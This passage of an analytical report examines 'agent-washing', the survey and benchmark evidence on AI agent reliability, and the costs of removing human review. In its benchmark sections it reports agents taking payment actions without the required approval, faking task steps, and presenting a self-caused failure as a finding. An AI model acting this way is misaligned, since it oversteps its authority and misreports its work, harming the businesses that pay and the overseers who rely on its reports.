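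The firm's earlier study of "AI-powered" products had similar results. Berman, the firm's chief executive, describes showing 767 people marketing pages for four real products, with or without terms such as "AI-powered" and "generative AI". The term "generative AI" significantly lowered what people expected of a product. The AI wording left trust mostly unchanged and raised the price people would pay for only one product, the email program Superhuman. The participants were ordinary users rather than professional buyers, and only 15% used AI every day. *Using the term ‘artificial intelligence’ in product descriptions reduces purchase intentions* (2024) reports a similar reaction in experiments at Washington State University. People read descriptions of products such as televisions that differed only in whether they mentioned artificial intelligence. The mention lowered people's emotional trust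 in the product and their intention to buy it.

Berman suggests that companies keep using the label because of investors, search rankings and the fear of falling behind competitors. If so, much of the labeling isn't aimed at the people who will use the software.

### Higher expectations, same behavior

An AI label can raise expectations in other settings. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026), 28 students clicked on targets with an ordinary office mouse in three rounds. Before one round, the researchers falsely told the students that predictive AI would steady the cursor. Before another, they falsely said that a sensor under the left hand would let AI adjust the mouse to signals such as heart rate. Expected performance on a seven-point scale was 3.6 for the plain mouse and about 5.6 for each fake system.

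The students then performed about the same with all three. Their combined score for speed and accuracy was 5.54 bits per second with the plain mouse, and 5.57 and 5.60 with the fake AI. Their ratings of workload and usability did not differ significantly either. Still, some described the "AI" mouse as smoother and faster, and none suspected a trick.

The mouse study probably overstates the effect of the label alone, because the researchers also staged a setup error, displayed invented settings and strapped a dummy sensor to a small computer. They also asked the students how they would do "compared to the other configurations", which encourages a higher score for whichever mouse has the extra technology. People may also believe a researcher in a laboratory but treat a marketing page as advertising, which would explain why the AI label raised expectations in the mouse study and lowered them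 in Berman's.

*AI Washing* (Leffrang and Mueller, 2023) also found a gap between expectations and behavior in an earlier pair of experiments on advice. Labels on algorithms changed what people said about the algorithms, but there was no sign that they changed how closely people followed their advice. People did follow human advisers more closely when a label suggested greater expertise.

A vendor may also lose little if customers find out that it exaggerated. Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla (2025), in *AI-washing*, told 401 Americans what a fictional health insurer claimed about its use of AI, and then what it really did. People thought worse of the insurer if it had falsely denied using AI, but falsely boasting about using AI had no measurable effect on their attitudes or on whether they would renew. However, people have particular reasons to dislike a health insurer that hides an algorithm,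 and a company that paid for an agent and received a chatbot has more reason to be angry than the study's participants did.

### When the software becomes an "employee"

Unlike these experiments, *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) measured how carefully people check an AI's work, although it tested the label "AI employee" rather than "agent". In a 2025 study by MIT Sloan Management Review and the consulting firm BCG, 76% of executives already saw agentic AI more as a coworker than as a tool (Fortune, 2026). Of the 1,261 managers whom Wiles and colleagues surveyed, 23% said their organization listed AI agents on its organizational or workflow charts.

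In the experiment, 813 of these managers each had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. Finance managers reviewed budgets, and human resources managers reviewed job descriptions. The researchers told some managers that they had drafted the documents with an AI tool, others that an AI employee called ALEX-3 had drafted them, and the rest that a human employee called Alex had. The documents were the same in all three groups.

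Across the whole sample, the wording made no significant difference to any of the main outcomes. It did affect managers whose own organizations already listed AI on an org chart. When they thought an AI employee had written the drafts, their accuracy score, which counts both missed errors and false alarms, fell by 7 points from 44, or about 16%. The share who asked for another person's review of the documents rose by 22 percentage points from 50%. They also assigned about 9 percentage points less of the responsibility to themselves and 8 more to the AI. MIT IDE, a research center on the digital economy, quotes a manager from the study at a company that had named its agent Kevin, where people say "Kevin made a mistake" when something goes wrong.

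This is the best evidence so far that a name can weaken supervision of business software, but it has limits. The paper is preliminary, and three of its four authors work for BCG, which advises companies on AI. If the 23% share held in the experiment, the affected group was about 190 people, or some 60 per wording. Companies chose whether to put AI on their charts, so managers at those that did may differ from the rest in other ways. The descriptions also differed in length of service. Managers had "recently started" using the AI tool, but ALEX-3 had worked for them for six months, and it is reasonable to check a colleague of six months less closely than a new tool. However, the human Alex had also been there for six months, and managers checked Alex's work about as well as the tool's, so length of service can't be the whole explanation.

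BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports that managers found 18% fewer errors but omits the main qualification, that the effect was confined to companies with AI on their organization charts. Managers checked the AI's work less carefully, but they didn't recommend removing the check, and the experiment found no sign that the "employee" label made them want to give AI more authority.

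### Why the label can matter when it fools nobody

In the wording experiments, the label "agent" didn't make buyers want the product more or trust it more. These results count against the simplest account of agent-washing, in which a buyer reads "agent", believes it and pays for something worse. However, each buyer was judging one page for an inexpensive tool, and didn't have to satisfy colleagues or explain the choice to a board. Nobody asked them how closely they would supervise the product.

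Suppose the company with the missing chairs is now choosing software for its finance department, and everyone involved is skeptical of marketing. The label can still affect what they buy and how many clerks they keep, because the people at each step of the purchase pass a simplified description of the product to the people at the next.

### Board pressure and the agent budget

Purchases often start with pressure from senior executives. In a 2025 IBM survey of chief executives, reported by APMdigest, 64% said the risk of falling behind drives them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understand the value. Only a quarter of their AI projects had delivered the expected return. BCG (2026) surveyed 2,360 executives and found that 94% of organizations would keep investing in AI even if it didn't pay off that year. Western chief executives were more likely than those in the East to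 say they were investing because of pressure or to avoid falling behind. In a Harris Poll survey commissioned by Dataiku, an AI software company, 80% of chief executives believed that a failed AI strategy would put their job at risk by the end of 2026, according to Fair Play Talks. IBM, BCG and Dataiku all sell AI products or advice, so they benefit when executives worry about falling behind, but the executives themselves have little reason to invent motives that make them look hasty.

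A chief executive might promise the board "agents in finance by summer". The finance director then has to buy something that fits the promise. An excellent product called an "invoice assistant" doesn't fit, but the same product called an "invoice agent" does, even if the finance director knows they are identical.

The people who will answer for the software's mistakes may have little say in buying it. In the BCG survey, 72% of chief executives said they were the main decision maker on AI. EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* (2026) reports that few of the 1,667 executives surveyed, all responsible for AI, controlled the investment decisions. IBM (2026) also found that two-thirds of chief information and technology officers answer for AI systems they do not fully control. IBM sells software for controlling AI, so it has a commercial interest in this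 finding.

In G2's August 2025 survey, *A Leap of Trust*, 40% of companies had a budget of at least $1 million for agents, including cloud services and staff. G2 surveyed 1,035 people who make or influence software purchases for their companies. It runs a software marketplace and review site and earns money from software vendors, so it benefits when buyers feel good about agents. BCG likewise treats "agentic AI" as a separate part of the AI budget, and expects it to take 60% of AI spending at the companies whose chief executives are most enthusiastic about AI.

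Vendors use the "agent" label to compete for this money, and buyers can use the label to get access to it. A finance department that has spent its ordinary software budget can still buy an "invoice agent", and the accountant who approves the spending doesn't judge what the software can do. Philip Carter of IDC warned in IT Brew of a later consequence, "agent sprawl", in which a company pays for many agents that nobody uses or that don't deliver what it expected.

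Agent budgets have since come under more scrutiny. EY (2026), a consulting firm that advises on AI, found in July that most senior leaders were reconsidering their approach because of the cost of tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge. These costs may lead buyers to ask what an agent does for its price, but they also give buyers a reason to look for savings elsewhere, such as in staffing.

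### The request for proposals and the demonstration

A large company usually lists its requirements in a request for proposals and invites vendors to bid. If one requirement is "agentic AI: yes or no", any vendor who answers "yes" gets full marks on that line, and the purchasing officer adding up the scores may not know what counts as an agent. The company would do better to describe the job it wants done, such as resolving a short delivery without a clerk's help and stopping for approval before paying more than $5,000.

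The label can matter even earlier, when the company decides which vendors to invite. G2's *2026 Buyer Behavior Report* (2026), a June survey of 1,038 buyers, found that eight in ten had used an AI chatbot to find software in the previous two years. Of those, 80% had bought from their first shortlist in at least three of their last five purchases, compared with 65% of other buyers. If a buyer asks a chatbot for "AI agents that process invoices", it will probably return products whose websites use those words. G2 didn't test this. It also sells a service that shows vendors how often chatbots recommend them, so it has a reason to stress chatbots' influence.

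Buyers come to the demonstration with doubts. In G2's 2025 survey, only 48% trusted what vendors said about their agents' abilities and reliability, and more than 70% thought that agents were overhyped compared with the results so far. This fits the wording experiments. Buyers trusted an explanation of how the agent works more than any other signal, and G2 advises vendors that buyers who understand the steps will be more comfortable giving the agent autonomy. The advice is sensible for sales, but a buyer can learn from a clear explanation only what the invoice agent is supposed to do when chairs are missing, not how often it succeeds.

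Other questions that buyers ask also leave the product's error rate unknown. Rory O'Brien of Tonkean told IT Brew that buyers should ask what intellectual property a vendor has, because a vendor with only "really good prompts" probably has a shallow product. But a vendor could own several patents and still sell a product that pays the wrong supplier. Once the company chooses a vendor, its security team reviews the product, and 39% of buyers in 2026 called this review the largest cause of delay. The review mainly covers who can access the company's data. It can take weeks and still not measure the error rate, though everyone involved may feel they have checked the product thoroughly.

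### What the pilot hides

A pilot lets a company try the software on its own work, but staff normally supervise the pilot, and the results can leave out the work they do.

Suppose the finance department has four clerks, who work 640 hours a month between them and process 3,600 invoices. For one month, the department gives 900 of the invoices to the agent, and one clerk checks every payment before it goes out. The agent gets 600 right. The clerk spends a minute confirming each of these and ten minutes correcting each of the other 300. According to the project report, the agent processed 900 invoices and 99% of the payments were correct.

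Both statements are accurate, but the agent and the clerk achieved the 99% together. The agent alone was right two-thirds of the time. The report may also omit the clerk's 60 hours, because the project team filed them under "training the agent". At full volume, the same checking would take 240 hours a month, or the time of one and a half clerks. The agent is still worth buying at a reasonable price, because it frees two and a half clerks. But a plan based on the report might keep only one clerk, who would be 80 hours short every month.

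The name can make this mistake easier. If the software is called an assistant, the clerk's corrections look like part of normal use and somebody will budget for them, whereas calling it an agent makes them look like early problems that will soon pass. This can happen even when the vendor has described the software accurately and the project team has recorded every payment correctly.

In G2's 2025 survey, 63% of buyers said their agents needed more human oversight than they had expected, and 9% said they needed less. G2 attributes the gap to badly structured data, the difficulty of programming agents and limited trust in the technology. It doesn't report where buyers' expectations came from. The label "AI agent" may have contributed, but people underestimate the work involved in most new software.

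### From pilot to business case

The project team now has to persuade the chief financial officer (CFO). In 2026, 49% of buyers told G2 that their CFO had reversed a purchase in the past year after the buying team approved it. G2 also reports that three in four buyers expect a positive return within six months of signing. Six months is enough time to cut a job but may be too short for a rare and expensive error to appear.

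The label affects which savings the team can claim. If an assistant saves each of four clerks an hour a day, the clerks are less rushed, but the company still pays four salaries. An agent that "processes invoices" seems to do a clerk's whole job, so the team can count salaries as savings. G2 makes a similar argument, claiming that people often waste the time chatbots save them and that fully autonomous agents remove a bottleneck, "humans managing the loop". On this view, removing the reviewer is the product's main benefit.

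G2's own figures don't support removing approvals to save money. It compared companies where agents act first and people learn about it afterwards with companies that require approval or set limits on each action. The median saving was 38% in both groups, but the companies that kept approvals or limits were twice as likely to report savings of 75% or more. G2 attributes this difference to the other companies not allowing for the cost of repairing mistakes. The savings are buyers' own estimates, and companies that keep approvals may also be better run in other ways. The survey's headline figure, a median saving of 40% per unit of work, is for each company's "most mature workflows", so a team that applies it to the whole finance department is projecting from the best case.

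The spreadsheet may be the last place anyone could notice the missing 80 hours. The financial officer sees a saving of three salaries and a pilot with 99% accuracy, and approves the purchase because the figures add up. Nobody has made a false statement, but the officer could find the problem by asking how many of the 900 payments the clerk had changed.

### What goes into the contract

The contract can undo some of the label's effect by stating the autonomy level, the limit above which the agent must wait for approval, and what the vendor owes for a wrong payment. If it specifies only "an AI agent for accounts payable", the vendor could deliver an assistant, or release an update that makes the product pay invoices automatically, and the buyer would find it hard to object to either.

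Buyers are asking for terms that limit their risk. In G2's 2026 survey, 70% said that the pace of change in AI was pushing them towards shorter contracts, and 29% wanted contracts of less than twelve months. The share who preferred to pay by outcome rose from 11% to 23% in a year. As described earlier, paying by outcome rewards the vendor when the agent acts on doubtful cases. A short contract lets the company drop bad software within a year, but the company would still be without the three clerks.

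### How much autonomy buyers accept

In its 2025 survey, G2 asked buyers about the highest level of autonomy their organizations allowed agents for each of ten actions. The table shows five of these actions.

| Action | High autonomy | Mixed | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block a suspicious internet address | 54% | 34% | 12% |
| Reorder goods under an existing contract | 51% | 37% | 12% |
| Publish a blog post | 49% | 40% | 11% |
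| Approve invoices under $5,000 | 48% | 38% | 14% |
| Give a refund within company policy | 47% | 38% | 15% |

The share of buyers who allowed high autonomy was surprisingly similar for all ten actions, between 47% and 54%. It was almost the same for blog posts as for payments, even though a company can delete a bad post in seconds but may never recover a wrong payment. Perhaps G2 chose actions that buyers consider equally safe, or perhaps many buyers were giving a general opinion of agents rather than weighing each risk.

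The survey also found that 34% of companies follow what G2 calls a "let it rip" approach, in which the agent acts and people correct it afterwards. This is the observer level on Feng and colleagues' scale. Almost 80% planned to give agents more autonomy over the next year. G2 doesn't report whether these companies had measured an error rate first, so readers can't tell how much of this autonomy was premature. G2's separate collection of customer reviews suggests more caution, since only 8% of reviewers put their organization at "total autonomy" and 47% chose "autonomy with guardrails".

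People are much stricter about letting agents buy software. In 2026, 47% of the buyers G2 surveyed would let an agent research products and make recommendations but leave every decision to people, and another 21% would allow research only. 9% would let it buy within approved limits, and 2% would let it buy without prior approval. But when G2 asked about particular tasks, 31% would let an agent handle purchases from approved vendors, and 28% would let it handle routine renewals. Buyers seem to accept more autonomy when asked about a narrow task than when asked about agents in general. Vendors who want customers to switch off approvals might do better to describe the task plainly than to use the word "agent".

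Other surveys from late 2026 also give very different figures for how many companies let AI agents act on their own. Gadgets Magazine's *EXECUTIVES LIKE AI'S PRODUCTIVITY BOOST, BUT FEW TRUST IT TO ACT* (2026) covers a survey of 1,333 senior leaders by TCS, which sells IT services. The survey found that only 10% of enterprises let agents carry out decisions without human approval. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports an August survey by the research arm of VentureBeat, a technology news site. In that survey, 56% of organizations that use autonomous agents either let them make some changes to live software without human review or planned to within a year. VentureBeat's figure is higher partly because it includes plans, leaves out companies without such agents, and counts companies that allow only certain changes. The same question had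 produced 75% in July. Some companies may have become more cautious, but the 19-point fall could also come from a different mix of respondents.

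## How agents' measured performance compares with the label

Whether the companies in these surveys gave agents too much autonomy depends on how often the agents make costly mistakes. In 2025, when vendors were relabelling many products, the best AI models failed most of the office tasks researchers set them. The best models of late 2026 do much better, so some claims that were exaggerated then are fair now. But these models often can't repeat a success, and a company that stops checking an agent's work needs the agent to succeed nearly every time.

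### Why one success proves little

The invoice agent might take 20 steps to settle the dispute over the missing chairs, from opening the invoice to scheduling the payment. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, the chance that it gets all 20 right is 0.99^20, or about 82%. It would then mishandle almost one dispute in five. To settle 99% of disputes correctly, it would have to get 99.95% of its steps right.

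This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the agent corrects none of them. An agent that noticed and fixed half its errors would settle about 90% of disputes correctly. Errors also tend to occur together, since an agent that misreads the quantity on the invoice will probably get the email to the supplier wrong too. If the same number of wrong steps falls in fewer disputes, more disputes have no errors, so the true figure could be above 82%.

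Researchers can avoid these assumptions by giving an agent the same task several times. *τ-bench* (2024), a test for customer service agents, introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks. An older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. If the agent settles the chair dispute correctly in 6 of 8 trial runs, the runs form 28 possible pairs. Both runs succeed in 15 of these pairs, so pass^2 is 15/28, or 54%. At least one run succeeds in 27 of them, so pass@2 is 27/28, or 96%.

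Pass@k counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. This suits programming, where automatic tests can pick out the attempt that works, but not supplier payments, which a finance department can't repeat until one is right. Pass^k counts a task as solved only if all k attempts succeed. If it is much lower than pass@k, the agent's success depends heavily on chance, as *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) explains.

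### Office work in 2025

In *TheAgentCompany*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2024) built a simulated software company with its own websites, files and chat program, in which AI models played the other employees. The best agent, which ran on Google's 2025 model Gemini 2.5 Pro, finished 30.3% of the 175 tasks. It averaged 27 steps per task, with each call to the AI model counted as a step. If the steps had succeeded or failed independently, that score would mean the agent got nearly 96% of them right. An agent like this could therefore look impressive for most of a demonstration even though it fails most of its tasks.

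The agents did worst at data science, administration and finance, where many models completed no tasks. Much of this work, such as filling in a spreadsheet with information from several colleagues, is easier for people than programming. Xu and colleagues suggest that developers had concentrated on programming, and that models see few financial records in training because companies keep them private. Some agents also faked steps they couldn't complete. One couldn't find the right person to ask in the chat program, so it renamed another user to match.

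Seven months after Salesforce began selling Agentforce, its own researchers published *CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025), which tested nine models on sales and customer service work using Salesforce's software and invented customer records. The best model succeeded about 58% of the time when the request contained everything it needed, but only about 35% when it had to ask the user for missing information. The researchers examined 20 of that model's failures and found that in nine it hadn't asked for everything it needed.

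Without special instructions, the models almost never refused to reveal confidential information. When the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro to refuse such requests, it refused 24% of them, up from less than 1%, but its score on ordinary customer questions fell from 39% to 33%. The best models scored 83% or more on tasks that followed an established process, but companies can often automate such tasks with fixed rules instead. Huang and colleagues tested the models in a standard research setup rather than in Agentforce, so the scores don't measure what Salesforce's customers received. They do support Gartner's June judgement that models weren't yet mature enough for complex goals.

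### The same kind of work in 2026

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested older and newer models 20 times each on the same 507 business tasks, such as refunding part of an order, changing a hotel booking and updating an insurance claim. OpenAI's o3-pro, a leading model of mid-2025, succeeded in 19% of attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 66.5%. On the car insurance tasks, the figures were 3% and 66%. Most of the authors worked at Microsoft, which sells agents and has no obvious reason to make them look unreliable.

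Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts and got 47.5% of the tasks right in all 20 attempts. If its chance of success had been the same on every task, it would almost never have succeeded 20 times in a row, so its failures must be concentrated in certain tasks. A company could supervise such an agent fairly cheaply once it knew which tasks those were. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model that companies can run on their own computers, succeeded in 52% of attempts, but it got only 11% of the tasks right every time and another 11% wrong every time. On the remaining 78%, its results varied between attempts, so a company would have to check nearly everything.

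A buyer couldn't see this difference in a demonstration. If a vendor picks one of the 507 tasks at random and the agent gets it right, the chance that this is a task the agent got right all 20 times is 71% for Claude Opus 5 and 21% for Qwen3.8-27B.

Newer models did not always score higher. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58% of attempts, compared with 65% for the older GPT-5.4. A vendor that switches to a newer model may therefore make its product worse at a particular customer's work, even if the new model is better in general.

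Most failures began when a search found nothing or a tool returned an error and the agent didn't recover. Sometimes the agent carried on as if the action had worked. Many failed attempts ended normally after the agent had changed the records. A clerk who reads only the agent's closing message would miss these failures, so a proper check has to include the records.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested whether agents' reliability improves as fast as their average success. They ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two sets of tasks, repeating each task five times. They scored consistency on each task as (2p − 1)^2, where p is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Average success rose a lot over the period, but consistency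 stayed low and overall reliability improved only slightly. Many models were also sensitive to wording. For example, "end my plan" might get a different result from "cancel my subscription".

The models got better at estimating their overall chance of success, and the newest broke far fewer rules. But on one of the two task sets, they got no better at identifying which of their own answers were wrong. This is a problem for any product that passes doubtful cases to a person, because the product has to recognize the doubtful cases first.

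Poor tests can also make agents look worse than they are. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. The models scored much higher on the 26 sound tasks than on the full set. The study ended before the strongest models of late 2026 came out, and Claude Opus 5's 47.5% suggests at least one newer model is fairly consistent.

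### Payments before approval

*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, October 2026), the test closest to the invoice example, gave four recent models eight attempts at each of 50 banking tasks. In half the tasks, the agent received its whole assignment at the start. In the others, a simulated bank employee supplied information, approved requests and sometimes changed the instructions. The table shows how often each model met every requirement.

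| Model | Whole assignment at the start: average attempt | Tasks passed all eight times | Instructions during the task: average attempt | Tasks passed all eight times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 55% | 32% | 42.5% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42% | 24% | 44% | 8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 38.5% | 0% | 36.5% | 4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 34% | 4% | 36.5% | 0% |

The scores are low partly because the grading is strict. An agent could send all the money to the right place and still fail for overwriting a colleague's note, which happened in 31 of 32 attempts at one financing task. The results are also imprecise because each half has only 25 tasks. The 95% interval for Sol's 55% score runs from about 40% to 70%.

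Other failures would have cost a customer money. In one task, the agents had to credit a merchant's account for returned goods and charge the processing fees. All four models charged the fees twice, in 27 of 32 total attempts, by subtracting them from the credits and then collecting them again as a separate step. This usually left the merchant $344.20 short. Each action looked reasonable by itself, so a clerk reviewing them one at a time might have approved both.

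The agents didn't always wait for approval, either. On nine tasks that required permission before a payment or similar action, they took the action in 255 attempts, 31 of them without permission. In another ten, they had permission but used the wrong amount, five times too high and five times slightly too low. Gemini once read that its latest request was still pending and transferred $51,800 anyway, when it had permission for only $43,650. Grok never broke the rule, although it completed fewer of the tasks in the first half than any other model, so a model that completes more tasks isn't necessarily more likely to wait for permission.

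These results show that a review step can fail even if the reviewer is careful. A company can tell an agent to wait for approval, or it can set up its payment system to reject unapproved transfers. Only the second method works if the agent ignores its instructions. A vendor could truthfully describe either one as "requires approval", so a buyer has to ask which one the product uses.

### Work to an employee's standard

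Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

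Hong and colleagues count 65% as a failure, because someone would still have to find and fix every mistake. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models and limited the length of their output so tightly that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models, which a manager reading the write-up could easily have believed.

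A second round of tests in November used newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Fable 5.2. The two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores, so a buyer who relied on that index would have expected them to do about equally well.

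The failures on every task partly reflect Epoch's choice of tasks. Before publishing the October results, Epoch had removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If a test drops the tasks that models have mastered, the models will fail most of what remains. In the November round, two Claude models matched a contractor's standard at analyzing a data center. Epoch's work also calls for more judgment than most invoices do, so an agent that fails there might still be good at accounts payable.

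### Has progress made the 2025 warnings obsolete?

The case for ignoring the old warnings is strongest in software. Leading models now often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The newsletter Latent Space, whose writers had early access to GPT-6 Astra, described it in September as one of the first models that are "fully capable AI Engineers". This is an opinion rather than a measurement, but few experienced programmers would have said it of any model in June 2025.

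Agents have also become much better at operating ordinary programs. In Xu and colleagues' simulated company, some agents could not get past a welcome message that they needed to close. OpenAI now advertises that GPT-6 Astra can fill in online forms and update customer records. The company reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and took about 40 minutes per task. Its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

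Even the claim that agents learn from experience has become partly true. Ou found in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.2 improved substantially over ten plays of a board game, which no earlier model had done. But a board game has fixed rules and a clear result. An invoice agent may never find out that it paid the wrong amount, in which case it can't learn from the mistake.

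Many of the 2025 warnings about what agents can do are therefore out of date. A vendor whose product runs on a leading model can now fairly say that the product plans its own steps, works in several programs and finishes long tasks. But "touchless" and "no human intervention" are claims about how rarely the product makes a serious mistake, and no test described here supports them for general office work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that the business professor Ethan Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI", meaning a system with broad but uneven abilities. A company that stops checking such a system's work needs to know which tasks it does badly.

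The product a customer buys may also run on a much weaker model than the leading ones. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports a test of 18 models in simulated nine-hour workdays. Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon completed 55.4%, but 13 of the others completed fewer than 20%. A vendor could honestly call a product built on any of the 18 models an agent.

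Cost gives vendors a reason to choose the weaker models. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) says that many tasks already "can't justify paying for Fable 5.2". According to Mowshowitz, Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. If an invoice dispute took 200,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens, the model alone would cost $2 without discounts. The vendor described earlier, who charges $1 for each settled invoice, would lose money on every such dispute.

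This problem should shrink as prices fall, and Fable 5.2 is already considerably cheaper than Fable 5.1. Vendors can also train a small model for a particular job. Li and colleagues raised Qwen3.8-27B's score from 52% to 61% by training it in their simulated environment, which put it ahead of GPT-6 Astra. Because they tested it in the same kind of simulation, it might gain less in a real company.

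An agent's performance also depends on the software around the model. In Xu and colleagues' test, OpenAI's GPT-4o finished 8.6% of the tasks in one agent framework and 4.0% in another. A vendor who quotes the underlying model's benchmark score has therefore not shown how well the product works. Lassiter and Bent add that programs need different tests depending on whether they call tools, pursue a goal over many steps or adapt over time, although vendors may call them all agents.

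Real companies also have messier records than simulated ones. *WorkWorlds* (2026) criticizes two earlier benchmarks because their simulated companies contain only the systems and data the tasks need, with no history of past operations and no employees who see things differently. In a real company, the warehouse might record 100 chairs while the purchasing system shows 120, and only the warehouse manager knows that the other 20 arrived a week later. An agent that does well with clean records may pay the wrong amount for the chairs.

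Finally, companies may respond to a better agent by letting it do more. Suppose an agent gets 4% of invoices wrong and can pay at most $500 per invoice, so wrong payments cost the company at most $20 per invoice on average. A new model cuts the error rate to 1%, and the company raises the limit to $5,000. The agent now makes a quarter as many mistakes, but they could cost up to $50 per invoice on average.

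## How human review steps are removed

A company that raises its agent's payment limit from $500 to $5,000 removes a review step for every invoice in between, even if nobody there describes it that way. Companies also reduce review when they cut reviewers from the budget, check only part of the work, turn on automatic approval, move reviewers to other jobs, or give reviewers so much to approve that they stop reading. Many companies still keep people closely involved. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems by Pan and colleagues, in which 68% ran at most ten steps before a person intervened and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results.

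Dropping a check can be a good decision or an expensive one, depending mostly on a number that few companies measure well.

### What a review step is worth

Suppose a firm's agent processes 10,000 invoices a month. Clerks review all of them at a cost of $2 per invoice and catch 70% of the agent's errors. A missed error costs the firm $300 on average.

If the agent gets a share p of invoices wrong, review prevents an average loss of 0.7 × $300 × p, or 210p dollars, per invoice. Review pays for itself only if that amount is more than $2, so the break-even error rate is 2/210, or about 0.95%.

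The firm believes that p is 0.1%. If so, review prevents 21 cents of losses per invoice and costs $2, so the firm would gain $17,900 a month by stopping it. But if p is really 2%, the agent makes 200 errors a month, of which the clerks would catch 140. Without review, the firm saves $20,000 but loses another $42,000 to errors, so it is $22,000 a month worse off.

A firm that removes a human review step sees the saving in the next month's payroll. The resulting losses come later, spread across many suppliers' accounts, and the firm may never discover some of them.

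How much review is worth also depends on how many errors the reviewers catch:

| Share of errors caught | Break-even error rate | Monthly value of review, after its cost, if p is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.74% | $34,000 |
| 70% | 0.95% | $22,000 |
| 30% | 2.2% | −$2,000 |
| 10% | 6.7% | −$14,000 |

A firm whose reviewers catch only 10% of errors would save money by ending the reviews, but it might do better to find out why the reviewers miss so many.

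The average cost of an error is also hard to measure. Suppose that one error in a thousand is a $200,000 payment to a fraudster and the others cost $100 each. The average is then about $300. At 200 errors a month, the fraud happens about once every five months, so a three-month trial would probably include no fraud. The firm would then put the average cost at $100 and the break-even rate at 2.9%, and decide that review wasn't worth paying for at a p of 2%.

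### How a firm comes to believe 0.1%

A vendor might advertise that its agent is "99.9% accurate", meaning that it reads 99.9% of invoice boxes correctly. If each invoice has 20 boxes and errors are independent, about 2% of invoices will contain an error, because errors add up over boxes as they do over an agent's steps. The vendor's figure is correct, but a buyer who takes it as the share of correct invoices will underestimate the share with errors by a factor of about 20.

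A pilot can lead to the same mistake if its report leaves out the clerks' corrections, as in the earlier example. Here the clerks correct 140 of the 200 errors before payment and miss 60. Perhaps ten of the 60 are found by the end of the month, since overpaid suppliers have little reason to complain. The project team reports ten wrong payments out of 10,000, or 0.1%. Even if auditors later found all 60, the rate would be only 0.6%, still below break-even. Counting only the errors left after review gives 0.3p, so a worthwhile review looks wasteful whenever the true p is between 0.95% and about 3.2%.

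The firm estimates p much more accurately if it counts the clerks' corrections. They corrected 140 invoices, or 1.4%, which is enough to justify keeping the clerks. But a low number of corrections can mean either that the agent is good or that the clerks are barely checking its work. If they catch only 5% of the errors, they will correct ten invoices, and the firm will again conclude that p is 0.1%.

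A false claim about reliability can also change how carefully a reviewer works. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, tested this on AI reviewers rather than people. An Anthropic model checked 40 short financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure, and its instructions stated how much time checking and missed errors would take. The model let no wrong figures through when Lijo gave it the true error rate. When Lijo told it that the rate was 3%, it checked nothing in 29 of the 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. By the estimates in the instructions, this saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but added 135 minutes of later repairs. An added warning to treat the claim as unverified made little difference.

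The briefs were otherwise identical, so the stated error rate caused the change. However, the model's instructions encouraged it to calculate using that rate, while a clerk with a vendor's brochure might ignore the rate or never read it. The closest test on people is still the "AI employee" experiment by Wiles and colleagues, which found an effect only among managers whose companies already listed AI on their organization charts.

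Lijo also calculated the time lost to misplaced trust, using a simple model in which a person decides how long to look for an error. Suppose finding an error takes five minutes on average and missing one wastes ten hours. Someone who thinks the AI is ten times more reliable than it is appears to save about 12 minutes per task, but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the missed errors are counted. Someone who thinks it is ten times less reliable than it is loses only about seven minutes. Believing an exaggerated claim therefore wastes more time than believing an equally wrong pessimistic one, at least while the AI makes enough errors to be worth checking.

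### Cutting review in the business case

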